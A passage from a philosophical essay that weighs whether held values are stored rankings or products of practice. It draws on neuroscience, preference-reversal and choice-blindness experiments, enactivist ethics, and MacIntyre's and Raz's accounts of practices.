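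Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode amounts of value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce about the same response as one offer of 0.10 ml, even when the monkey has never seen that combination before. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had run this test. They also see a deeper problem. Scientists can measure an animal's values only through its choices, so neurons that track value perfectly would be indistinguishable from neurons that track preference, whatever produced that preference.

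The stimulation experiments partly answer this by showing that the area's activity affects choices and doesn't merely accompany them. But the steering neuron in the simulated robot also affected behaviour. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, add that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. In rats performing a task that separates learning from choosing, value signals in this area affect choices only indirectly, through a learning process elsewhere in the brain. If that is right, these signals work more like Edelman's value systems than like a table of scores that the animal consults.

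### What a brain without values would still contain

Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn directly what to do. They borrow the idea from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward. In one well-known model, a "critic" learns to predict how much reward a situation will bring, and an "actor" learns tendencies to act without ever learning what each action is worth. The tendency to repeat an action gets stronger when the action brings more reward than predicted and weaker when it brings less.

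They illustrate this with four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After learning, the actor's tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but nothing in the actor shows that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

A 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues gives this idea some support. People learned which of two options was more likely to win them a reward, and separately which of two other options was less likely to bring a punishment. They then chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one. An option that sometimes brings a reward is worth more than one that sometimes brings a punishment, but people tended to choose the punishing option. This makes sense if they had learned to favour it over its original partner without learning what it was worth. Hayden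 and Niv admit that models with values can account for some other effects of context on choice, if the values adjust to the range on offer.

Hayden and Niv's view is compatible with at least a modest version of stored values. The actor's tendencies are inside the agent, exist before the choice and cause it. During learning, they might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, which is a ranking of the four actions. This ranking isn't a scale of worth that covers every good, but the stored-function view doesn't require one.

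Padoa-Schioppa's opposing account in neuroscience doesn't fit the idea of storage perfectly either, because it holds that the brain computes the value of an offer when the offer matters. A monkey that values grape juice more than apple juice must already have something that produces this preference, but recordings of neurons responding to an offer don't show what form it takes. Both accounts describe only mechanisms, so a practice-based theorist can accept either.

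A monkey's preference for grape juice is very different from a value like honesty, because it involves no standard that the monkey could feel ashamed of failing to meet. The neural evidence would bear more directly on held values if researchers found that people use the same kind of scale when deciding whether to keep a promise, and could show that the scale existed before those people began to deliberate.

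### Preferences that depend on how one asks

If people carry a ranking of options around with them, different ways of asking about it should give the same order. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that they often don't. In their first experiment, 173 students considered pairs of bets in which one bet offered a high chance of a small win and the other a lower chance of a larger win. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost identical:

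0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The students first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price they would accept for each. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Reversals in the opposite direction were much rarer, so careless answers can't be the whole explanation.

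Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between bets. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win, because that is also a sum of money, and then doesn't reduce it enough for the poor odds. In a straight choice, the chance of winning counts for more. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted when they paid people according to their answers.

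As Hayden and Niv explain, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct preferences when asked for them and don't read them off an internal value function. Some constructed preferences will still be consistent, because people often construct them the same way each time. Hayden and Niv point out that many simple rules of thumb would work like this. A person choosing between two flats might compare rents first, and neighbourhoods only if the rents are similar. She can choose sensibly without giving either flat an overall score.

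An economist who believes in an inner rational agent could reply that the students do have a real preference and that one of the two questions distorts it. But neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the better guide to their real ranking, so the economist would need an independent reason to prefer one of them. Otherwise the hidden ranking explains nothing that the two methods of answering don't already explain.

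But few people would expect a student to have a stored opinion about a 33% chance of winning $16. She would have to work it out, and the concerns she works from don't seem to change between the two questions. She wants to win money and would rather not lose any, both when she chooses and when she names a price. The experiment is evidence against a complete stored ranking of options, but it gives little reason to doubt that some stored concerns go into the calculation.

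### Moral opinions that people didn't express

Moral opinions might be harder to change than prices for bets. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with a conjuring trick. They asked 160 people in a park in Sweden to complete a survey, rating 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current issues such as government surveillance of email.

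Participants filled out a survey on a clipboard. Some statements on the first page were on a thin slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page over and exposed the same statements with their meaning reversed. The experimenters then asked the participant to turn back to the first page, read three statements aloud and explain the ratings. Two of the three had been reversed. A woman who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now found her own mark beside the statement that it should be permitted.

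Most reversals went unnoticed. Participants immediately spotted 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed issues. Hall and colleagues also counted a reversal as corrected if the participant said afterwards that something had felt wrong, but the total was still only about 47%. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many of them argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

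Indifference alone doesn't explain why people missed the reversals. The experimenters left out neutral ratings, and the undetected reversals moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Nearly a third of reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at detecting changes. But the more strongly people agreed or disagreed with a particular statement, the more likely they were to correct it, and politically active people noticed changes to current issues more often than to abstract principles. Something about the original position evidently persisted, at least for some people.

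This failure to notice a mismatch between what one chose and what one gets is called choice blindness. Researchers first found it when people chose between photographs of faces, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* lists later demonstrations in consumer choices and political preferences. A 2018 follow-up by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues suggests the effects can last. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, they secretly altered some of the political opinions people had given. A week later, those who had accepted the altered answers still leaned towards them, and the shift was larger among people who had also argued for them.

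Some of this may have less dramatic explanations. People normally have good reason to trust a form they filled in themselves, and someone who sees her own mark beside a statement may conclude that she must have thought it through earlier. Admitting a mistake to a stranger can also be embarrassing. Hall and colleagues tried to reduce this embarrassment by telling participants that the researchers had no political agenda and wouldn't judge anyone's opinions, and those who had missed the changes seemed surprised when they learned of them. These explanations may account for why people accepted the altered answers, but they don't so easily account for how readily people could argue for them.

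### Stable values and constructed preferences

Psychologists who study broad values over several years find much more stability. They usually ask people how important goals such as security, tradition, achievement and helping others are to them, then ask again later. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley did this with 3,962 New Zealanders over three years (*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, 2016). People largely kept their positions relative to one another, so those who cared more than most about tradition at the start usually still did at the end.

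When values do change, they tend to change in an orderly way. In 2009, drawing on four longitudinal studies, Anat Bardi and colleagues reported that when one value became more important to people, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall. This pattern would be surprising if people invented their values each time they answered a questionnaire.

A practice-based account could also explain these results, because many things about a person's life stay the same for three years. She may have the same job, friends and church, all of which encourage her to care about the same things. A practice-based theorist would expect her answers to be stable as long as these activities continue. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow people whose activities and relationships had changed abruptly, and see whether their values changed and how fast. Bardi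 and colleagues did find that the values of people whose lives had changed more also changed more. That fits the practice-based view quite well, though a stored value could also change in response to experience.

The stability studies and the experiments on constructed preferences are compatible because they mostly measure different things. A person who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head works out the answer on the spot, using arithmetic she already knows. Similarly, the doctor may have to work out what to say to a patient whose family has asked her to keep quiet, and her conclusion might depend on who raises the matter first. This doesn't show that her concern for honesty began during the conversation. Someone who cares about both privacy and public safety can argue for or against email surveillance without changing what she cares about.

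So constructing a preference on the spot doesn't show that the value behind it was constructed too. But one principle in the park survey is harder to explain this way. In its original version, protecting citizens' personal integrity was more important for a society than promoting their welfare, and the reversed version put welfare first. The principle ranks one value above another rather than deciding a particular case, and people missed its reversal about as often as they missed the others. They may have cared about both integrity and welfare all along, as the stability studies would suggest, but there is little sign that most of them had a settled ranking to check their answer against.

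A defender of the stored-function view can say that the ranking exists but people have poor access to it, which would fit many other psychological findings about self-knowledge. The evidence for the ranking would then have to come from what people do when welfare and integrity conflict, which the survey didn't record. This gap also limits what a practice-based theorist can conclude from the survey, since a man who argues for reading everybody's email may still refuse to let his employer read his.

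## From survival to ethical values through relationships

The enactive definition ties value to what keeps a self-sustaining process going, usually metabolism. This explains why sugar matters to a bacterium, but not why people care about things that make no difference to their survival, or sometimes about things that shorten their lives. For example, a man who won't let his employer read his email isn't trying to stay alive. Neither is a doctor who gives a patient an honest prognosis, and she will be worse off if the hospital sacks her for it.

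### Conflicts between a person and her body

Di Paolo and colleagues ask how a person's body can keep working to survive after she has deliberately taken an overdose. If all value came from staying alive, her body's response would be good for her, and her decision could only be a mistake. An autoimmune disease reverses the conflict, because the person wants to live while her immune system attacks her own tissues.

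Andreas Weber, who had argued alongside Varela that organisms have real purposes, seems to have traced all value to survival. Di Paolo and colleagues read his 2003 work as claiming that whatever is of value to an organism ultimately derives from its metabolism. A defender of this view could argue that even the doctor's honesty may indirectly serve survival, because honest people keep one another's trust, groups whose members trust one another do better, and human beings rarely survive alone.

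Di Paolo and colleagues answer with the example of a smoker, whose metabolism may explain his addiction even though smoking isn't about survival in the way that breathing is. Similarly, survival may explain why humans became able to value honesty, but the doctor cares whether her patient knows the truth. She might go on caring even if she learned that lying kept groups together just as well. Di Paolo and colleagues allow that Weber's reduction may be adequate for simple organisms, in which little comes between a need and its satisfaction.

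They prefer the idea that one organism can contain several self-sustaining processes, each with its own identity and values. Varela called the organism a "meshwork of selfless selves" and thought that in humans the mesh extends beyond the body into language and social life. On this account, metabolism conflicts in the overdose with whatever process sustains the self that speaks and decides.

This doesn't explain the overdose as well as it first appears to. The self that speaks and decides also ends when the body dies, so by the enactive definition the overdose is bad for that self too. An enactivist could look for a process that outlasts the person, such as a political movement that continues after a hunger striker dies for it. Di Paolo and colleagues allow for identities that extend beyond the individual. But someone who takes an overdose only to stop her pain isn't sustaining any such process.

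Another question is whose values these are, and why the decision belongs to the person but her liver's breakdown of the drug doesn't. Di Paolo and colleagues say that Varela's phrase avoids the question of how different values form a single self, and they count that question among the remaining mysteries.

### Habits as self-sustaining patterns

Habits are good candidates for processes that sustain themselves without serving survival. Each day's practice makes a pianist more likely to play the next day, and if she stopped for years the habit would fade. In 2014 Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran modelled such habits with a simulated robot. Whenever the robot went through a sequence of sensations and movements, it became more likely to go through a similar sequence again. Under some conditions it settled into self-sustaining patterns of behaviour that depended on its body and surroundings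 as well as its controller.

Enactivists extend the idea to all the habits that make up a person's way of life. An injury to a pianist's hand may not shorten her life, but it threatens the way she lives, so it is bad for her in a sense that metabolism can't explain. This account therefore improves on those that derive all values from survival.

Treating every entrenched habit as a value also counts too many things as values. A man who had bitten his nails for thirty years would value nail-biting, and a smoker would value smoking even while throwing his cigarettes away. By Kubala's standard, neither man necessarily values his habit, because he may not think his urges are merited or treat them as reasons.

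An enactivist could reply that a habit becomes a value only when much of the person's life depends on it. That rules out nail-biting, but perhaps not smoking. A smoker may write with a cigarette in his hand and take all his breaks with other smokers, while his resolution to quit is a day old and nothing depends on it yet. Most people would still say the resolution is closer to what he values, presumably because he uses it to judge the rest of what he does.

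Habits support Barrett's suspicion that each of an organism's several selves would value only its own persistence. Nothing in the smoking habit could give the man a reason to stop, but other people could. Enactive accounts of ethics begin with interactions between people.

### Interactions with a dynamic of their own

Two strangers walking towards each other in a narrow corridor step to the same side to let each other pass. Both then move to the other side and block each other again. Neither wants this, but each attempt to end it keeps it going. In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) argued that an interaction can take on a form of autonomy in this way. It depends on what the participants do, but it also affects what they can do, and neither controls it.

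They also extended sense-making from the single organism to encounters between people. In participatory sense-making, people arrive at the meaning of a situation through their interaction, and that meaning may be one that none of them had beforehand. Colombetti and Torrance (2009), in *Emotion and ethics*, borrow an example from the psychologist Daniel Stern. A nine-month-old girl grabs a toy, lets out an exuberant "aaaah!" and looks at her mother. The mother shimmies her shoulders for about as long as the cry lasted and with the same intensity. She joins in her daughter's excitement without copying her, since she answers a sound with a movement.

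Colombetti and Torrance think that De Jaegher and Di Paolo's account focuses too much on this smooth coordination. Other feelings depend on being aware that the other person is different from oneself. In shame, someone feels judged by another person and agrees that what she did was shameful. Shame brings the account closer to held values than the corridor example does. A doctor who blushes when a nurse catches her fudging a prognosis feels the nurse's disapproval and agrees with it.

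Two strangers trying to pass each other in a corridor are an awkward example for anyone who wants to derive values from the autonomy of interactions. If their repeated sidestepping is a self-sustaining process, then by the enactive definition another matching step is good for the process, although both people would hate it. An interaction can sustain itself without giving either person anything to care about.

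### Finding another person by touch

Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, ask whether two people catch each other's eye because each has already recognised the other as a person, or recognise each other because their eyes have met. To study this, Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, limited what each of two participants could perceive to a single bit of information at any moment. Each participant used a device to move a point, or avatar, along an invisible line, and the only sensation was a tap on the finger, which was either on or off.

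Each participant could meet three things on the line:

- a fixed object, which the partner couldn't feel
- the partner's avatar
- a "shadow", which stayed at a fixed distance from the partner's avatar and copied its movements

The partner and the shadow moved identically and produced the same sensation. But when two avatars met, both people felt it, and when one person touched the other's shadow, only the person touching it did. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares two avatars meeting to mutual eye contact, and touching the shadow to looking at someone who is looking away. The participants had to click when they thought they had found each other, and nobody told them that the shadow was a copy.

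Most clicks were correct, but *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* (2014) explains that people were about as likely to click after touching the shadow as after touching the partner. They succeeded because they touched the partner more often. When two avatars met, both participants felt the contact and tended to stay, so they kept meeting. A person who touched the shadow might also stay, but the partner had felt nothing and moved on. Suppose someone touches the partner 60 times and the shadow 20 times, and clicks after one touch in ten. She will click six times on the partner and twice on the shadow, even though she can't tell them apart.

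Some enactivists concluded that social interaction can be part of social understanding itself, and not only an aid to it. Critics have objected that the interaction did not improve each participant's explicit judgment about what she had touched. The objection is fair, since the pair solved the problem without either member knowing the answer. *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* and a later experiment, *The Feeling Is Mutual*, tried to study awareness more directly. In the later experiment, each pair played as a team for 20 one-minute trials. Each player could click only once per trial, and the team gained a point if the click was right and lost one if it was wrong. After each trial, the players rated how clearly they had experienced the other's presence. They reported clearer experiences when both had recognised each other, but not when only one had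 recognised the other.

These experiments are about detecting another person, which is different from caring about one. A burglar listening for footsteps also wants to know whether somebody is there. The experiments support the more limited claim that two people can achieve something through their interaction that neither achieves alone. This claim is necessary for the ethical proposals but far from sufficient.

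### Ethics as something that happens between people

Varela's lectures on ethics became the book *Ethical Know-How*. As Colombetti and Torrance describe it, he objected to treating morality mainly as deliberating and applying principles. His examples were immediate actions, such as rushing to help at a street accident. The helper sees that somebody needs help and acts without first consulting a rule. Seeing the need already involves feeling and readiness to act.

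This matches the practice-based picture of the doctor, who usually knows how to begin a difficult conversation without working it out. But Varela's examples concern only what one person does. Colombetti and Torrance argue that the main ethical theories share this limitation, whether they focus on producing the best results, following the right rules or developing a good character. They want to also appraise the interaction itself.

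Their main example comes from a handbook for carers by Perrin and May. Audrey has fairly advanced dementia and can say only a few phrases. At a mealtime, a care assistant spoons food into her mouth while looking out of the window, and Audrey's eyes move from side to side, searching for a face. Later that day, a new, untrained volunteer pulls up a low stool and sits with her face close to Audrey's. The volunteer gives Audrey sips of tea, and they beam at each other. When the volunteer strokes her face, Audrey nuzzles in for more.

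Colombetti and Torrance think that blaming the care assistant and praising the volunteer, as most people would, overlooks how each episode developed. Audrey's search for contact and the assistant's avoidance of it reinforced each other, while over the tea each woman's smile encouraged the other's. Colombetti and Torrance therefore recommend paying less attention to individual praise and blame and more to the quality of the exchange. They also think people should accept some responsibility for what they dislike in how others act, and share the credit for their own good behaviour.

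Colombetti and Torrance are right about the tea, because the volunteer couldn't have produced that happiness without Audrey's response. They are much less convincing about the meal. Audrey was already looking for a face and could do little else, but the assistant could have turned her head. The assistant is clearly the one who should behave differently next time, and an approach that makes Audrey partly responsible for her own neglect is mistaken. They do say that they are supplementing the usual theories, not replacing them, and they suggest that the assistant may have been tired after a long shift. But her tiredness would be a reason to hold her employer responsible as well, not Audrey.

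The story also gives little evidence of what either person values. The volunteer is warm for only a few minutes, and the assistant could be distracted during one meal and still care about her patients. A relationship lasting months would be better evidence of the volunteer's values, and on a practice-based view it could be part of what it is for the volunteer to hold them.

Enactivists have since developed a broader ethics of participation, drawing on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who distinguished norms from values. Norms belong to an existing pattern, such as a healthy body or a well-run hospital ward, and last as long as the pattern does. Values concern how that pattern might change. On this view, an act is moral to the extent that it joins with other acts, including other people's, and makes further development possible. An immoral act destroys the meaning of what others have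 done and stops further acts from building on it.

The philosopher Nel Noddings gives the example of a pupil who learns exactly what the teacher set out to teach but comes to hate both the subject and the teacher. The lesson has closed off much of what the pupil might have gone on to do.

This partly answers Barrett, because value no longer lies in keeping something the same. But "value" has changed its meaning. It now depends on what an act allows to develop, and nobody can specify that in advance. So this ethics lacks the precision that biology gave to the account of the cell.

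### Values as constraints on a whole activity

The psychologist Bert Hodges and his colleagues developed ecological values theory, which moves values still further from the individual. It draws on the work of James Gibson, who studied perception by considering animals and their surroundings together. In this theory, values are constraints on a whole system of agents, activities and surroundings. These constraints limit what people can do, but they also make the activity possible.

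Someone driving to her grandmother's house has a goal, obeys traffic rules and relies on physical laws such as the laws of friction. According to the theory, these aren't enough to explain driving or to judge whether she is doing it well. Traffic works only if drivers also respect values such as speed, accuracy, safety and fairness. No value permanently outranks the others. Driving safely may require her to slow down, or to speed up when joining a motorway.

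Values differ from goals in two ways. A driver can reach her grandmother's house and be finished, but she can't finish being safe. People can also use a value to criticise their own attempts to follow it. A driver who has always thought of safety as driving slowly may discover that her slowness leads other drivers to overtake dangerously. Because she values safety, she then has a reason to change how she tries to be safe.

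The ecological theory provides a standard for judging habits, which the account of habits lacked. Even if a man has followed other cars too closely for thirty years, the habit is still bad by the standards that make driving possible. Enactivists would agree that values aren't located in any one part of the agent, but they start with a living being that has something at stake, while the ecological theory starts with the whole system.

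Given that starting point, the theory is mainly about the standards of an activity rather than the values people hold, and it leaves open how anyone comes to hold those standards. Standards of safety apply to a driver who cares nothing about them as much as to a careful one. To explain how the two drivers differ, the theory needs to add something about their conduct, feelings or inner states, and a defender of stored values could add a stored value.

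### Whether something ought to matter

These theories all describe things that matter to people or to the activities they take part in. An ethical theory also has to say when something ought to matter to someone who doesn't care about it. Enactivists who write on ethics admit that their approach isn't a complete ethical theory and that no general rule can settle ethical questions. Still, some of their claims imply that certain interactions are better than others, which raises the question of what makes them better.

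Good coordination can't be the source of ethical values. Two bullies egging each other on may be as attuned as Audrey and the volunteer. Colombetti and Torrance could answer that the bullies' interaction with their victim is blocked, but this answer assumes that the victim's part in the interaction counts. Simondon's test has the same difficulty, because stopping the bullying closes off possibilities for the bullies, just as the bullying does for the victim. An ethics of participation sides with the victim and holds that caring for the oppressed means breaking the patterns that hold them back. Almost everyone would agree, but they would be relying on a judgment about which possibilities deserve protection.

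Varela's know-how needs a similar judgment. Without thinking, one person runs to help at an accident and another crosses the road to avoid a stranger of a different race. A tradition of training can help correct the second response. Colombetti and Torrance describe a Buddhist exercise in which people cultivate compassion first for those in obvious misery, then for themselves, someone they love, someone to whom they are indifferent, and finally someone hostile. If the exercise works, people who practise it will come to care more about the suffering of hostile people, but anyone who takes it up for this reason already thinks they should care more.

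Ecological values theory has the clearest account of obligation. Drivers have to look where they are going because driving is impossible otherwise. This gives a reason to anyone who wants driving to continue, but the account works less well for fairness. According to the theory, unfair driving eventually threatens the whole activity. Yet in some cities the police clear the roads for officials' motorcades, and people have kept driving there for decades. The motorcades are still unfair, and that seems to be a fault even if driving can continue indefinitely despite it. The demand for fairness therefore can't come only from what keeps driving going.

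Knud Løgstrup, a Danish philosopher whom some enactivists cite, offers a more promising route. He observed that people normally meet one another with trust. Someone who trusts another person is partly in that person's power, and Løgstrup thought this places an unspoken demand on the person trusted. A patient, for example, doesn't have to ask his doctor not to deceive him. But a swindler also understands trust, and he exploits it. Describing his victim's trust more fully won't give him a reason to be honest unless he already has some concern for the people he deceives.

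The argument is more convincing when applied to people who already care about something relevant. Medicine and psychology have often treated autistic people as objects of study without properly engaging with them, and autistic people have increasingly insisted on taking part in research about their lives. A researcher who wanted to understand autism had a reason to listen to autistic people even before she felt any sympathy for them, because she was failing by the standards of her own work when she left out what they knew from experience.

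## Practices and the goods internal to them

A researcher who ignores what autistic people tell her fails by standards that earlier researchers developed and her colleagues use to judge her work. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre based his account of the virtues on activities that have such standards. He called these activities practices and argued that each offers goods that people can't achieve, or even properly recognise, without taking part. If he is right, some of the things people value can't have been in any ranking of values they had before they took part.

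### What makes an activity a practice

In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an extract from *After Virtue*, MacIntyre (1981) requires a practice to be "coherent and complex". Chess qualifies but noughts and crosses doesn't, presumably because there is so little in it to be good at. He also counts football but not throwing a football skilfully, architecture but not bricklaying, and farming but not planting turnips.

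A practice is also cooperative and socially established. Two chess players try to beat each other, but they cooperate by keeping to the rules, and neither invented the game. Someone who invents a complicated card game and plays it alone hasn't started a practice, but the game might become one if other people took it up and began to argue about how to play it well.

Those arguments would be about standards of excellence, which MacIntyre thinks partly define a practice. A person who knows how the chess pieces move but doesn't know that one move could be better than another is hardly playing chess. People achieve the practice's internal goods, such as a well-planned attack, by trying to meet the standards.

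The definition ends with the claim that, over time, a practice extends both what people can do and their ideas of what they are trying to do. MacIntyre's example is portrait painting. Medieval painters of St Peter made icons, and nobody asked whether the face looked like Peter's. Some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters wanted a likeness, down to the lines around a particular woman's mouth. Rembrandt combined the two aims, and his naturalistic portraits were icons of a kind nobody had conceived before. Painters had become more skilful and had changed their ideas of what makes a portrait good.

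It isn't always clear what the definition excludes. MacAllister (2023) discusses MacIntyre's claim that teaching is only a set of skills and habits that serve other practices. On this view, a physics teacher takes part in physics but not in a separate practice of teaching. Joseph Dunne disagreed in a debate with MacIntyre. It is hard to see which part of the definition teaching fails to meet, since teachers judge one another's lessons and have often changed their ideas of what a lesson should achieve. MacIntyre says that the exact range of practices isn't of the first importance at this stage of his argument, but it becomes important if many values come from practices.

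### Habits, skills and institutions

Practices provide standards for judging the habits of the people in them. A pianist who always rushes a difficult bar plays it badly, however long she has played it that way. By contrast, a man who has bitten his nails for thirty years has a habit but isn't taking part in a practice, because he could have picked it up alone and can't do it well or badly.

Skills have standards, but a skill such as accurate throwing can serve the same purpose for centuries. MacIntyre says that a practice never has a goal fixed for all time. Participants change the goals of a practice as they go, so its history includes more than improvements in technique.

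Chess clubs, laboratories and hospitals are institutions, while chess, physics and medicine are practices. Institutions have to raise money, and they distribute it along with power and status. MacIntyre calls these external goods because there are always other ways to get them. Someone who wants to be rich can play chess professionally or start a business. MacIntyre thinks external goods are good, and that no practice lasts long without an institution to support it. But institutions can also corrupt practices. A hospital that pays surgeons by the operation gives them a reason to operate on people who don't need it.

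One person usually gains external goods at another's expense, whereas internal goods benefit everyone in the practice. When W. G. Grace changed the art of batting, he enriched cricket even for people who never scored a run.

### The child who stopped wanting to cheat

MacIntyre imagines persuading a clever seven-year-old to play chess with him once a week. The child does not particularly want to learn, so MacIntyre offers 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child tries hard to win, but while sweets are her only reason for playing, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. In time, MacIntyre hopes, she will discover the particular kinds of analysis, imagination and competition that chess offers, after which she would defeat only herself by cheating.

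Someone watching the child play may not notice the change. She still wants to win, and if MacIntyre watches the board closely, she may never have made an illegal move. The difference shows when he leaves the room. At first, a win she got by moving her bishop while he was away would have been as good as any other, because it earned the same sweets. Now it would be worth nothing to her, and she might prefer a hard-fought defeat.

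A utility function can represent this change. When she played for sweets, a fair win and a stolen win might both have scored 2 and a loss 1. Now a fair win might score 3, a fair loss 2 and a stolen win 0. This requires the outcomes to include how she won as well as whether she won, which decision theory allows. So the example doesn't by itself count against the stored-function view.

MacIntyre thinks that to enter a practice, a person has to accept that her own performance, and even her taste, may be poor by its standards. The numbers leave this out. A stronger player can show the girl that the attack she was proud of was unsound and worked only because her opponent blundered, whereas nobody could have told her that she was wrong to like the sweets she liked. If she cares about chess, she will then be less proud of the attack. In Kubala's terms, she now thinks that some of her feelings about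 the game are merited and others aren't.

The new reasons don't have to replace the old ones. A grandmaster can play for prize money and for the beauty of the game. MacIntyre accepts that great chess players can be mean-spirited, but he says that vicious players depend on other people's virtues to keep the practice going, and that they deny themselves its internal goods. The second claim seems too strong. A player who would cheat given the chance can still delight in a brilliant combination he found himself, though not in one that a hidden computer found for him.

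### Values that nobody can specify in advance

MacIntyre gives two reasons for calling the goods of chess internal. People can describe them only in terms of chess or a similar game, with examples from it, and they can recognise them only through the experience of taking part. One can turn this into an argument against stored values:

1. A person can recognise the goods internal to a practice only by taking part in it.
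2. So before she takes part, she has no inner ranking that gives those goods a place.
3. People do come to value such goods.
4. So they hold some values that no ranking they had beforehand contained.

This is a good argument against the view that people choose their activities by consulting a complete ranking of everything they might want from life. But defenders of the stored-function view can reply that the function could be learned during participation. The girl's first few months of chess may have left her with a new inner ranking, which then exists before each later game and affects how she plays. The stored-function view requires a value to exist before the occasion of choice, but not before the person first tries that kind of activity.

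A practice-based theorist could argue that what people learn in a practice is too complicated to be a function. In *The Practice of Value*, Raz (2001) compares John, who knows the bus timetable perfectly, with Jane, who is a good judge of wine. John could write down everything he uses to answer a question about buses. Jane takes many things into account when she picks a wine for a meal, and she could never completely describe how they affect one another. This counts against the idea that her values are a short list of principles, but she could still have an inner ranking that she can't describe. People can't state the rules by which they recognise faces either, and something in their heads presumably stores what those faces look like.

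A better response starts from the fact that the goals of a practice change as people take part in it. Suppose a collector has learned to rank portraits by studying fifteenth-century Flemish paintings, and then sees a late Rembrandt. By his ranking, the rough brushwork is a fault. But if he really cares about painting, he might come to think that his idea of a good portrait was too narrow. He couldn't reach that conclusion just by applying his ranking, because it depends on the idea he is correcting.

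A defender of stored values can plausibly say that something else in the learner did the correcting, perhaps a tendency to learn from painters who know more than he does. But then what he values depends partly on what painters go on to do, so nobody could have discovered it by examining him alone. What is stored guides him, but it doesn't contain the full ranking that defenders of the stored-function view say it does.

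MacIntyre's appeal to experience is of limited use here. People have to try pineapple to know what it tastes like, but that doesn't show that liking it depends on a shared activity with standards. He also allows that someone can judge paintings without being a painter, if they systematically learn what painters have to teach. The more important difference between chess and pineapple is that well-played endgames did not exist before chess, whereas pineapples were sweet before anyone tasted one.

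### Values that exist because of practices

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, built a general theory on this difference. His subject was what is valuable, not directly what people care about. His special thesis is that some values exist only if there are, or once were, social practices sustaining them. His general thesis is that, with some exceptions, all values depend on social practices, either in this way or by depending on other values that do.

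People sustain a value when they behave roughly as they would if they were aware of it, and do so because they openly believe that behaving this way is worthwhile. They don't have to understand the value well, and may even be wrong about what makes their conduct worthwhile.

Opera is Raz's clearest example. It began at an identifiable time, and nobody understands what opera is without some idea of what makes an opera good, such as words and music that enrich each other. So the people who created the art form also created the kind of excellence that belongs to it. Raz asks whether it makes sense to suppose that Joseph Haydn discovered a form of excellence that had always existed, unnoticed, when he transformed the string quartet.

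Some people would say that a value can exist before the practice it belongs to, and might compare Haydn to a mathematician who proves a theorem that was true all along. Raz concedes that part of his case shows only that values would be pointless if nobody could appreciate them, not that they wouldn't exist. The dispute hardly matters for a theory of held values, because nobody in 1300 could have cared about good operatic singing, whether or not its value already existed.

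Raz denies that his thesis makes values relative. On his view, a value applies everywhere once it exists, so opera can be good even in societies that don't think so. A value can also outlive the practice that created it. The practices that gave rise to Greek tragedy disappeared long ago, but people can still learn to appreciate its excellence.

He also denies that a practice makes a thing good. Flowers are a suitable birthday present partly because other people think so, but the beauty of lilies doesn't depend on what other people think. Similarly, opera is worth something because of its music and drama, regardless of how many people go.

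Different practices often have opposing standards, which Raz tries to accommodate without contradiction. Features that make a Byzantine church good would make a Gothic one bad, so he judges each church by the standards of its own kind and concludes, without qualification, that both are good buildings. He treats adversarial and prosecutorial systems of criminal justice the same way. According to Harcourt's review of *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, Raz has a similar aim in that book, which is to get people to accept legitimate differences between practices while still holding that values are universal.

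The special thesis doesn't cover purely sensory pleasure, the beauty of nature, the value of people themselves, or freedom, which people can have without anyone realising it. Raz thinks that being a valuer would have less point if there were nothing to value, but whether a person has value doesn't depend on any practice.

### The doctor as a member of a practice

A newly qualified doctor may start out like the child with the sweets. She tells patients the truth because the hospital disciplines staff who don't, and she would not object to a soothing lie that nobody could discover. After some years, she has seen a man use an honest prognosis to bring his daughter home from abroad in time, and she has learned how to talk to frightened people. Lying to a patient now seems to her like bad medicine, even if nobody would discover the lie.

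MacIntyre thinks that every practice requires honesty, as well as justice and courage, because people can't reach its standards unless they listen to criticism and answer it truthfully. If a surgeon conceals her mistakes, she and her colleagues can't learn from one another. This is a good argument for honesty between doctors, but a much weaker one for honesty with patients, who don't take part in that criticism. In 1961 Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the survey at another American hospital in the 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. The doctors in Oken's survey belonged to a flourishing practice, and they could be honest with one another while deceiving their patients.

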